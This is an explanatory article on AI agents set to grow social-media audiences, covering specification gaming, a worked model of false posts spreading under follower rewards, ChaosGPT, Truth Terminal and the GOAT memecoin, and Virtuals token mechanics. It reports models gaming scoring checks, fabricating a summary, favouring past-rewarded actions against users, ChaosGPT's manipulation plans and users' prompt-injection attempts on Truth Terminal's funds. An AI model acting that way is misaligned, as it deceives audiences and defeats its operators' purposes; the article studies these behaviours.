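# Autonomous agents told to grow social media audiences and what they actually do

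## Agents, audience targets and what counts as gaming them

Since 2024, companies, researchers and hobbyists have given AI agents accounts on X, LinkedIn, Substack, YouTube and other platforms and asked them to gain followers or listeners, make a profit, or raise the price of a crypto token. Agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, which lets them choose and carry out actions towards a goal. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it its goal and can change or stop it. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and schedule.

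Audience size is a convenient goal because the platform measures it for free and reports it within minutes. It is also risky, because a false or frightening post can win followers just as a good one can, and the follower count doesn't show which kind of post attracted them. Whether an agent drifts towards false or frightening posts depends on its instructions, who checks its output and how the numbers are used. Several of the best-known agents were never told to maximise followers.

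### The loop

The operator writes a goal into the prompt ("reach 10,000 followers by June"), usually along with a personality. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness shows it both at every step. The harness then fetches a feed of recent posts, replies and trending topics. The model drafts a post or chooses another action, such as a reply or a web search, and the harness carries it out through the account. Later the harness collects the likes, replies and new followers, and the model writes a note on what seemed to work. The next turn starts with the same goal, the stored notes and a fresh feed.

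Eliza, an open-source harness popular with crypto projects, has a named part for most of these steps. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a character file that holds the agent's persona and posting style, and "clients" that connect the agent to Twitter or Discord. "Providers" supply live context such as market data, and "actions" let the agent do more than talk, including placing buy and sell orders. "Evaluators" extract facts from conversations, build long-term memory and can track progress towards a goal.

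Chirper.ai is a social network whose users are all agents. Each agent has a backstory and a memory of its past actions, and at every step it receives a prompt to choose from a list of actions (post, search, like, reply, follow). *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) collected 7 million English posts from about 32,000 of these agents over roughly a year.

An agent in either design pursues an audience only if someone puts that target in its prompt. For example, in *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), which simulates a social network, the prompt gives the agent the score from its best round so far, a summary of what it did in that round, and the instruction that its only goal is to increase a weighted mix of rewards.

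An agent of this kind receives its audience metrics only as text, so deleting its notes returns it to its starting behavior. Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that outputs resembling those that scored well become more likely even when no score appears in the prompt. Giving an agent its metrics as text takes little more than an account and a prompt, while training requires access to the weights and a way to turn audience response into a training signal, as in experiments that reward models for winning an audience.

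### Five labels and the evidence for them

Critics of these accounts use several words loosely, which obscures useful distinctions. The examples below all concern an imaginary agent that runs a gardening account.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy measure | A countable stand-in for what the operator really wants | The operator wants people to garden better and counts followers |
| Specification gaming | Meeting the letter of a goal or measure while defeating its purpose | The agent follows thousands of strangers because some follow back, and none of them read it |
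| Fabrication | A false statement by a model, with or without evidence that it meant to mislead | A post cites a university trial of coffee grounds that never took place |
| Deception | Causing false beliefs in others in a way that serves the agent's goal, with evidence beyond mere error | The agent's notes record that the trial is fictitious and that posts about it win followers, and it posts about the trial again |
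| Manipulation | Influencing people by exploiting weaknesses or emotions instead of giving reasons | "Your soil is poisoning your children. Follow before this disappears" |

Knowing what the operator wanted is enough to identify a proxy measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the familiar example of recommendation feeds. The designers wanted to help people find worthwhile content but set engagement as the target, and the feeds produced misinformation along with engagement.

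*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the measure but that the developers or users did not intend. On a public account, the score is easy to check, but judging intent requires the real instruction and some idea of its purpose. An agent that follows thousands of strangers is not gaming its target if the operator only wants a large follower count to show investors.

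One of the researchers' eight test settings comes close to audience-building. A model handles customer service for a fictional startup and is told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for belligerent simulated customers than for friendly ones. In another setting, a model must summarise an article whose file is empty, and any answer in the right format passes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code and then made up a summary.

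All the frontier models tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings, and explicit instructions against it reduced the rate, but not to zero. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs, gamed its task 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. These models are now at least a generation old, but the result is relevant to any agent with a follower target, because its model may already have learned to game tasks while training on mathematics and code.

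Fabrication is the easiest label to establish because it only requires checking the statement. If the coffee-grounds trial does not exist, the post is a fabrication regardless of what produced it.

Deception is hard to define, partly because researchers disagree on whether it requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition that requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses a functional definition that leaves intent aside. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and that action benefits or could benefit the sender. The survey proposes three observable tests to separate deception from ordinary error: the false claim becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender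 grows, it recurs reliably in similar situations, and it demonstrably changes what people believe and do.

The functional approach has the advantage that an operator can apply it by no longer crediting the agent for followers and seeing whether the falsehoods become rarer. Its weakness is that, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues, output that looks deceitful does not establish a deceitful mechanism, since chance or inaccuracy can produce the same text. A screenshot of a false post therefore supports "fabrication" but no stronger claim. Private notes that contradict a public post are probably the best evidence available to an outsider, though *AI Deception* acknowledges that it remains uncertain whether a model's printed reasoning amounts to genuine intention.

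In assessing manipulation, it is useful to separate the tactics an agent uses (process) from their effect on people (outcome). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers counted how often a model used manipulative cues and separately measured how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. A jump in followers is therefore not evidence of manipulation, whereas false urgency in a post is evidence of a manipulative process even if nobody follows the account. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and an agent on social media can also manipulate people by frightening them with true information.

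In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) characterize manipulation by four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A follower target gives an agent the incentive from the start. They note that an incentive to manipulate does not show that a system acts on it, and that longer horizons give more room for manipulation, which matters for an agent that runs for months.

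### An illustration: from 5% false posts to 60%

In a hypothetical example, an agent posts in rounds, and 5% of its first-round posts contain a false claim. Each false post gains 14 followers and each accurate one gains 10. After every round, the harness sets the next round's mix of false and accurate posts in proportion to the followers each kind gained.

If *p* is the share of false posts in one round, the share in the next is 14*p* / (14*p* + 10(1 − *p*)). The odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), are simpler to follow because they grow by a factor of 14/10 = 1.4 each round. They start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Ten rounds multiply them by 1.4¹⁰, about 29, which brings them to 1.52, a share of about 60%. The share rises slowly at first, to 7% after one round and 22% after five, and passes half in the ninth. Over the ten rounds, average followers per post rise only from 10.2 to 12.4, so an operator who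 watches the follower count sees an improvement of about a fifth while false posts become twelve times as common.

This depends on some strong assumptions. False posts must keep their 14 to 10 advantage however many of them readers have seen, with no corrections, unfollowing or suspension. Followers must be the only thing that determines the mix of true and false posts. Some posts must be false at the start, and copying a successful post must copy its falsehood as well as its style. There must also be enough posts for the average difference to outweigh chance variation between individual posts.

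Small changes would stop or reverse the growth in the share of false posts. If each false post later loses the account five followers, its net gain falls from 14 to nine, and the false share shrinks from the start. An approval gate, where a person must approve each post before it is published, would stop the growth by catching two in every seven false posts. The average gain per false post would then be 14 × 5/7 = 10 followers, the same as for a true post.

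None of the arithmetic assumes that the model intends to mislead anyone. But the false posts multiply reliably because they attract followers, and if readers follow because they believe the posts, the pattern meets all three of the survey's tests for deception. A definition based on intent would not count it as deception. The difference matters little to the account's readers, but it determines whether an operator should fix the harness or distrust the model.

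Stored notes may produce something like this without any change to the weights. *TAME* (2026) argues formally that an agent that keeps whatever scored well may, in the extreme case, fill its memory with low-trust strategies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same process, in which high-feedback episodes enter memory and bias later decisions.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action with the best past ratings even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. One service agent, for example, offered refunds that nobody had requested. Because the researchers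 wrote these histories by hand, the figure is better evidence of how models respond to a skewed record than of how often such a record develops on its own, though simulated live conversations gave similar results.

### Degrees of autonomy

People call accounts "autonomous" even though they differ greatly in how much they do without a person. The least autonomous are AI characters whose posts a human team writes, perhaps with a model's help on the drafts. The team chooses what to post and is responsible for both the growth and the falsehoods. Other accounts use an agent that drafts posts for a person to approve or reject. More autonomous agents post without approval while an operator reads the posts and occasionally sends a steering message, an instruction that corrects what the agent is doing as it runs.

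*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) offers a finer scale, with five levels named after the user's role, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses to rate risk. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver", whose consent the agent seeks for consequential actions. At the fifth, the user is an "observer", who has activity logs and an emergency off switch but no other way to intervene. An agent that posts freely but receives steering messages falls between these two levels. The scale's entry for approvers raises the problem of disengaged users and meaningless approvals, which could easily arise when someone has fifty drafts a day to read. How often the approver rejects something is therefore more informative than whether approval is required.

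### HustleGPT and ChaosGPT

Two experiments from the spring of 2023 gained large audiences, though neither aimed to. On March 15, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100. Its only goal was to "turn that into as much money as possible in the shortest time possible", legally and without manual labour, according to the full prompt printed in Mollman (2023), *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. Fall promised to follow all its instructions and keep it updated on the cash total.

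GPT-4 proposed a website with affiliate links to eco-friendly products. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, GPT-4 also supplied a site design, a first blog post and prompts for a logo, and told Fall to spend $40 on advertising. Fall bought the domain and described the project in a Twitter thread. He had fewer than 4,000 followers a few weeks before Mollman's March 19 article and more than 96,000 by that date.

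Fall claimed $130 in revenue from the business, compared with about $7,700 from people who wanted to back the project. Harrison Dupré, in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, found placeholder text where the articles should have been, and a few months later the site was gone. HustleGPT was hardly an agent by the definition above, since a person carried out its every action. That person also gained the followers, who came to watch the experiment.

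ChaosGPT ran with far less human help. An anonymous programmer modified Auto-GPT, an open-source harness that let GPT models plan, search the web and save files, and ran it in "continuous mode", which keeps the agent running until it reaches its goals. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) and *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* together list five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality.

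The agent sought followers as a means to those ends. After a search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device, the agent proposed in its printed reasoning a tweet "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons". Know Your Meme's *Choasgpt* dates that tweet to April 5, 2023, and records a second one fifteen minutes later, about eliminating human beings, that drew about 112,000 views.

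In a second video, the agent chose manipulation as the most achievable of its goals. Harrison Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, quotes its plan to read the comments on earlier tweets, respond with a tweet promoting the cause, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to manipulate people's emotions. Vice reported that the agent's printed reasoning also mentioned concealing its true intentions, but the account then openly tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed" with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. The evidence comes largely from the operator's own videos, so outsiders cannot rule out selection or editing.

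The account had 19 followers when Vice first wrote about it, about 2,600 a week later and about 10,000 soon after. Harrison Dupré judged that most of the followers were onlookers and found more mockery than praise in the replies. Press coverage of an AI told to destroy humanity probably drove more of that growth than the agent's tweets did.

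## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is an AI account on X whose jokes inspired a crypto token with a peak market value of more than a billion dollars. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built and operates the bot. The token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), is a memecoin, so its price depends on attention rather than earnings or use.

No published account of the project contains an instruction to maximise followers or the price of a token. The closest thing to a stated purpose is a July 2024 post, quoted in Pirate Wires, in which the bot wrote that its job was to "make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the goatse singularity". Because the bot generated the post, it is weak evidence of what the operator wrote, but it matches what the account later posted.

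### Two chatbots and a religion

On March 19, 2024, Ayrey launched Infinite Backrooms, a website of automated conversations between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. He prompted one copy to dwell on consciousness and the other to simulate a computer, which made it drop its usual helpful-assistant manner. Pirate Wires reports that about a third of some 9,000 conversations converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, the copies invented a religion around "goatse", a 1990s shock photograph of a naked man stretching his anus. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that Ayrey published a mock-academic paper about the religion on April 20, with Claude as co-author.

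Ayrey then tried to make a model of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly. He fine-tuned, or further trained, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, on his own chats with Claude. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that the chats came to "maybe 500 megabytes". A coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused him something. According to Pirate Wires, the resulting model resembled the attention-seeking teenager Ayrey had been on early-2000s forums.

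That accident probably explains more about the bot's behaviour than any prompt does. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, followed the account from its launch and describes its recurring interest in "memetic fitness", an idea's capacity to spread. Unlike other agents, which chase an audience because their prompts set a target, Truth Terminal had no follower count to aim for. Its training text had left it fixated on spreading one particular joke.

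Truth Terminal's X account opened on June 17, 2024, according to Blockworks. Pirate Wires says it opened in July and had 8,000 followers after a week. Several other reports also say June, so that week was probably the one in July when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took an interest. The Information reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers before then.

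On July 8, Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal" and began negotiating with the bot in public. The bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to improve its model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The next day Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was funding Ayrey, and DL News describes the money as a donation to Ayrey for independent AI research.

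The bot also pitched Andreessen a token of its own. Only people with "a certain level of engagement with me on the site" could buy it, according to the pitch quoted by Squiffs in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Users promptly began replying to the bot in bulk, hoping to qualify. The token never came, and the replies slowly died down.

### The coin and the endorsement

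In October 2024 the bot posted about a new species of goatse called Goatseus Maximus, and said it would keep writing about it "until I manifest it into existence". On October 10 an anonymous user created a token with that name on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a memecoin on the Solana blockchain within minutes. According to DL News, the creator tagged the bot, and the bot endorsed the token in a series of posts, one of which called GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited".

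Reports disagree about how spontaneous the endorsement was. The Information reports that the bot promoted the coin "unprompted" by its operator. But Unchained quotes a message that Ayrey sent to the bot before the endorsement: "Apparently you've goaded the degens into making a goatse memecoin" ("degens" are reckless crypto gamblers). Squiffs adds that traders who had already bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it. According to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey later told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it backed the coin and approved the post because it said yes each time. Asking a model whether it backs a coin is different from telling it to, but the bot had heard about GOAT from the coin's creator, its holders and Ayrey himself, so "unprompted" is hard to defend.

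The story that the AI had launched the coin itself was simpler and more exciting, and it spread faster. Arthur Hayes, a well-known crypto trader, wrote that he had "immediately aped in" (bought without research) on hearing of "an AI launching its own memecoin and religion". Ayrey had said that neither he nor the bot created GOAT. Hayes's post documents a buyer putting in money because of a false belief about what the AI had done. That belief came from people retelling the story, and the bot's endorsement did not depend on it.

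### How attention filled the wallet

Pump.fun sets the price of a new token by a bonding curve, a formula under which each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes the curve as strictly increasing and convex, meaning that the price always rises with cumulative demand and rises more steeply as demand grows. The same sum therefore buys fewer tokens later, and early buyers profit only if others follow them.

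A post from a popular account brings in other buyers. Squiffs reports that GOAT's market value started at $4,000 and soon reached $19 million, 4,750 times as much. Ten dollars' worth bought at the starting price would have become $47,500 on paper, which helps explain why holders spent their days tweeting at Truth Terminal.

The process reinforces itself. The bot writes about a token, and users reply in the hope of a mention. Once someone issues a real token, its holders stand to gain from every post about it, so they reply more. Some also send the bot tokens as gifts, because its wallet is public and a gift to a famous wallet is a cheap advertisement for the coin. The wallet's growing value then becomes news, which brings more traders into the replies. Ayrey noticed this early, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes him writing that the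 coin creates "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

Lazar recounts that someone had already launched a coin in honour of Fi, another AI account, without much success. After Fi and Truth Terminal talked on X, a user invited Truth Terminal to share a Solana address so that people could send it GOAT, and the bot replied with one. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the crypto-tracking firm Arkham, reports that the address held 1.93 million GOAT within days, along with smaller amounts of other memecoins that people had sent "possibly for marketing purposes".

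The traders also changed what the bot wrote. After some users complained about its posts, Ayrey explained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". A branch is one possible continuation of the text a language model is given, so when nearly every reply in the bot's feed is about a coin, nearly every likely continuation is too. The audience steered the bot through replies alone, without a harness showing it a follower count or a price. In one case reported by Pirate Wires, the bot posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its exchanges about crypto.

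### What GOAT and the wallet were worth

Published values for GOAT range from $4,000 at its launch to $1.3 billion at its peak, and reports differ mostly because they come from different days. The token has a supply of roughly one billion, so a price of $0.30 implies a market value of about $300 million. Arkham's article is dated October 15 and values the bot's GOAT at $635,000, or $0.33 a token, while Protos gives a market value of $225 million for that day. But Arkham also puts the token above $300 million "six days after its launch", so its figures probably come from an update on October 16. The low on October 21 comes from The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*.

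| Date | GOAT's market value | Value of the bot's 1.93 million GOAT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2024, and soon after | $4,000, then $19 million | | Squiffs |
| October 14 | over $150 million | | Protos |
| October 15 | $225 million | | Protos |
| About October 16 | over $300 million | $635,000 | Arkham |
| October 20 | about $520 million ($0.52 a token) | $1.0 million | Lazar |
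| October 21, at the lowest | about $210 million ($0.21) | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| Between October 21 and 25 | almost $900 million ($0.85) | $1.6 million | Lazar |
| October 25 | about $700 million ($0.70) | $1.4 million | Lazar |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion | $2.5 million, if it kept them all | Pirate Wires |

The title "first AI millionaire" dates from October 20, when GOAT's price reached $0.52. Almost all of the bot's fortune was gifts from people who wanted the price to rise, and none of its holding was trading profit.

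Market value also overstates what holders could have raised by selling. When Unchained put GOAT's market value at $268 million, the two busiest pools for trading it held about $5.6 million between them. If half of this was GOAT and the pools used the standard rule, which keeps the product of the two token amounts constant, selling the bot's 1.93 million tokens at once would have raised about $440,000 instead of the $517,000 they were worth at the quoted price. The sale would also have lowered the price by 29% until new buyers came in. The gap would have been much larger for a holder of 50 million tokens. By October 25, Lazar thought enough people had joined for the bot to realise a good part of its million dollars.

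### What Ayrey controlled

The bot worked under a good deal of human control, though more enthusiastic writers describe it as more autonomous. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call it "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content independently. Squiffs begins by calling the account "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but ends by acknowledging its operators.

Ayrey's control began with what the bot read. According to Lazar, the bot received a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages, and Ayrey selected which posts it would answer. Because the account's text follows its feed so closely, that choice probably matters as much as any instruction.

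Ayrey also decided what Truth Terminal posted. Blockworks described its tweets as "approved to post by creator Andy Ayrey". According to Lazar, Ayrey said he didn't allow racism but did allow sexual content. He told Pirate Wires that he held back other material too, some of it so troubling that he hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma. He did more than veto tweets, telling Agnew that he would "select branches", find the salient parts, create further completions and steer towards novelty.

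Ayrey had full control of the money. Many users tried prompt injection on the bot, writing messages designed to make it transfer its funds to them. Lazar points out that this was futile, since the bot could act only through Ayrey. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) nevertheless describes Truth Terminal as the most famous agent with crypto access in the wild, a bot that received a wallet of GOAT and raised its value to over $1 million through promotion. The bot did promote the token, but we can learn little from this case about agents that can spend money, because this one couldn't. Protos adds that Ayrey modified the bot's code and could have shut it down at any moment.

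However, Ayrey has said, according to The Defiant, that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he adds no messages of his own to its prompts. His control and the bot's authorship can both be real, because he can choose among drafts without writing them. Suppose that one draft in twenty mentions a token. An operator who always publishes the first draft gets tokens in 5% of posts. One who asks for twenty drafts and picks one that mentions a token whenever he can gets them in 1 − 0.95²⁰ of posts, about 64%, and the model has still written every word. He could also use the twenty drafts to keep tokens out almost completely. But an operator can only choose from what the model produces. If every branch really was coin shilling in October 2024, Ayrey could have avoided the subject only by changing the feed or posting nothing.

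The second half of his statement is harder to reconcile with the message about the "degens" and his questions about whether the bot backed the coin. He may have meant that he did not tell the bot what to say, and a remark about news or a question is not an order. But both mentioned the coin to a model that tends to continue whatever it reads. Blockworks went further and suspected that he had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, given that hundreds of people had been promoting their own tokens to it for months. The newsletter calls this its "best guess" and offers no evidence beyond the coincidence.

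It is not known how much of the account's success came from the model and how much from Ayrey's taste, because he has not published a full set of rejected drafts and nobody has estimated the share of posts he steered. Researchers later made that kind of estimate for Moltbook, where agents posted for each other's votes.

### A typo and a 60% fall

On October 20, the day the wallet passed a million dollars, the bot posted that "grouops of meditating monks" had seen images of goatse. "I've never seen an AI make a typo," one trader wrote. Another called the misspelling "human error". Dozens of similar comments followed, and holders began to sell.

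A misspelling could do this because AI authorship was a large part of what buyers had paid for. Solana had millions of memecoins, most of them weak jokes about the news. Blockworks had noted that investors could justify choosing GOAT because AI agents had spent months bringing it about. If a man in New Zealand had been typing the posts, that reason for choosing GOAT over other memecoins no longer held.

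The price fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21 on October 21. The Defiant reported a loss of more than $150 million. With a billion tokens, a fall from $0.52 to $0.21 would reduce the total value by about $310 million, so The Defiant's figure probably covers only part of the fall. The price had recovered to $0.39 by the time the article was published, and it reached a new high within days.

The traders overestimated how strongly a typo pointed to a human author. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often a person makes typos than this particular model does. If a person misspells a word in one post in ten and the model does so in one in 10,000, as a polished commercial chatbot might, a typo multiplies the odds of a human author by 1,000. If the model does so in one post in twenty, the odds only double. Traders who knew only ChatGPT were assuming a rate like one in 10,000, but Truth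 Terminal's may well have been closer to one in twenty.

Ayrey said the bot's spelling "gets worse the longer it reads twitter" because it starts to model what it has seen in that session. This is plausible, since careless spelling in a language model's input makes careless spelling in its output more likely, and he had already trained this model on informal chat. But he published no error counts, so the explanation is untested. Comparing misspellings early and late in a session would have been a simple check.

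Better evidence about the typo would not have settled who wrote the posts. People use spellcheckers, so correct spelling can't prove that a machine wrote a post. Comparing writing styles might show that the words probably came from this model, but not how many drafts a person threw away first. Logs of the drafts would have helped, but Ayrey would have had to supply them from his own computer, and buyers would have had to trust that he hadn't edited them. Other developers have since tried to make it possible to prove that an agent acts independently of its operator.

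During the sell-off Ayrey also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, and promised not to sell until he had released a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. The Defiant reports that he had made "zero trades". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* paraphrases him more narrowly, as saying that he had not traded since the hype began. According to the same paraphrase, other people gave him the tokens and he passed some on to friends and AI researchers. He wrote that trading on his knowledge of how the bot worked would be unfair.

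Together his tokens and the bot's came to 3.18 million, which agrees with Blockworks' estimate that the two wallets held about 0.3% of the supply. Although the share was small, each ten-cent rise in the price added $125,000 to the value of Ayrey's own holding while he was deciding which of the bot's posts about GOAT the public would see. He made the disclosure eleven days after the coin's launch, so anyone who bought during the first rise could not have learned of the conflict of interest from him.

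### Art, alignment or promotion

Lazar places the project "between performance art, gonzo AI alignment research, and a pump-and-dump investment strategy". Each description has some basis, and all three could apply at once.

The easiest case to make is that Truth Terminal is art. Ayrey is an artist, he promised an artist's statement, and the account is a character with a consistent voice. Even Protos, which calls the popular version of events fake news, admires the story as a critique of short attention spans and neglected fact-checking. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a scholarly paper, treats the coin as a vivid example of "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. The bot wrote that it would bring Goatseus Maximus into existence by talking about it, and a stranger then created the coin. Others soon copied the formula. *Memes, Markets,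 and Machines* (2024) describes Zerebro, an agent that draws on the Backrooms idea for its content, and cites GOAT as proof that AI-generated narratives can have economic effects.

The Daily Dot credits an account called AISafetyMemes with making the story go viral. The account presented it as an AI that got money to help it "escape into the wild" and then spawned a $150 million crypto token. On this reading, the model had persuaded people to give it resources, which is an early step in many scenarios of AI catastrophe. Ayrey's account partly supports this, since he told Agnew that the bot's humour had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf. But the people behind the largest steps all had their own reasons. Andreessen was amused, the coin's creator saw a chance of profit, and donors wanted publicity for their tokens.

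Ayrey's alignment theory is that models learn from what people and other models publish, so he wants to fill the internet with varied and benevolent text in the hope that future models will absorb it. Truth Terminal illustrates the effect of training data fairly well, since a small and accidentally skewed set of chats produced a strikingly skewed character, but it doesn't test whether adding benevolent text to the internet would shape future models. He also called the episode a study of "memetic contagion and the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation", which is an odd description, since he supervised the bot's output. An actual study would have required running the same model with and without traders in its feed and counting the posts about coins.

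The more serious charge is pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up an asset they own and then sell it to the people they have attracted. The bot helped with the pump, and early buyers who made a profit did so by selling to later ones. The pledge not to sell, the public wallets and the small share of the supply all count against the claim that Ayrey took part in a dump, and there is no evidence that he sold GOAT during the October rise. In a fuller version of his disclosure on IQ.wiki, he wrote that he "certainly" hoped to benefit from the token but that trading on inside knowledge would go against his integrity. Protos argues that he still had legal duties over promotion and disclosure, despite the bot's supposed independence.

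Market promotion therefore describes what the account did for GOAT's holders better than what Ayrey intended. Specification gaming does not fit, because the bot had no known target to game. Deception is also a poor fit for the endorsement itself, which recommended the token while openly treating it as a joke. The most misleading part was the talk of the bot's autonomy, most of which came from people rather than the bot.

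### The bot, its foundation and the coin after 2024

Solana Compass reports that hackers broke into Ayrey's own X account on October 29, 2024, and used it to advertise a sham coin named after Infinite Backrooms, which earned them about $600,000. They did not get into the bot's account or its wallets.

Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that GOAT had stopped being the bot's main asset. Fartcoin began much as GOAT did, with an idea from an AI chatbot and a token issued by an unidentified person on pump.fun. Fortune (2024) reported in December that Fartcoin had reached a market value of $1 billion, and Pirate Wires puts its January 2025 peak at $2.4 billion. Unlike the influencer agents Luna and aixbt, Truth Terminal never had an official token.

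In October, Ayrey had promised to leave the bot's holdings alone until it had a transparent system of governance. On January 23, 2025, he announced a foundation to manage the bot's intellectual property and wallet, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). In the same announcement, he disclosed a private sale of Fartcoin, which followed discussions between him and a finance committee. Selling off-exchange avoids pushing down the public price. The buyer also had to agree to hold the tokens "responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*.

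The foundation lets the bot enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Ayrey regards it as a temporary step toward making the bot an autonomous entity, which has not happened yet. Solana Compass, in a profile written in October 2025 or later, calls the foundation the Truth Collective and reports that the project's roadmap still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term goal.

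By March 2025 the account had about a quarter of a million followers, more than double its October count. Ayrey had turned to Upward Spiral, a research lab where Truth Terminal talks with AI researchers and others in a forum meant to give it kinder habits. Pirate Wires describes its conversation there as often "sweet" and says it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. GOAT passed $1 billion in market value after the events of October and then fell sharply. The bot still posted on X, and Ayrey still decided which of its replies appeared.

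## Luna and aixbt, influencer agents with tokens of their own

Luna, an AI pop singer, and aixbt, an AI crypto commentator, have official tokens, unlike GOAT, which Ayrey could say a stranger had issued. The people who run Luna and aixbt therefore have a direct financial interest in making them popular. Both tokens come from Virtuals Protocol, a platform that since October 2024 has let people issue a token for an AI agent on Base, a blockchain developed by the crypto exchange Coinbase. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) counts more than 17,000 agents launched there by September 2025.

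### How attention becomes money

To launch an agent, its creator pays 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token. Virtuals then issues a billion tokens for the agent and sells them on a bonding curve, much as pump.fun does. Once buyers have put in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, according to the crypto news site Forkast, the agent's token moves to a pool on Uniswap, an automated exchange, where it trades against VIRTUAL. The Korean exchange Coinone reports that Virtuals locks this pool for ten years, which should stop a creator from emptying it and disappearing.

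A new agent can't do much. The crypto research firm Four Pillars reports that Virtuals unlocks an agent's abilities, including posting on X by itself and owning a wallet, as the token's market value rises. The first buyers are therefore betting on a character that can't help raise the token's price until the price has already gone up.

Small trades can move these prices a lot. Under the pool's constant-product rule, a purchase worth a tenth of the VIRTUAL in the pool raises the price by 21% (1.1² = 1.21). Market value is the price multiplied by all one billion tokens, so it also rises by 21%. If the pool holds $1 million of VIRTUAL and the agent's tokens have a market value of $50 million, a thousand followers who spend $100 each would add about $10.5 million to that value.

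The creator earns money from trades whether the buyers gain or lose. Forkast describes a 1% tax on trades along the bonding curve, with 70% going to the creator and 30% to the platform's treasury. Another Forkast article puts the creator's share of trading fees at 30%, so the split may have changed or may differ between stages. On $1 million of trades taxed at 1%, the creator would get $7,000 under the first split or $3,000 under the second.

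The platform benefits in a second way. People must get VIRTUAL before they can buy any agent's token, so each popular agent adds to the demand for VIRTUAL.

Virtuals also planned to have users pay VIRTUAL for each request to an agent. The agent's treasury would use this income to buy back and destroy tokens, making the rest scarcer. In the platform's early months, however, Four Pillars found that these functions were not yet active and that most people were there to speculate. At that stage, the price of an agent's token depended on what its audience would pay.

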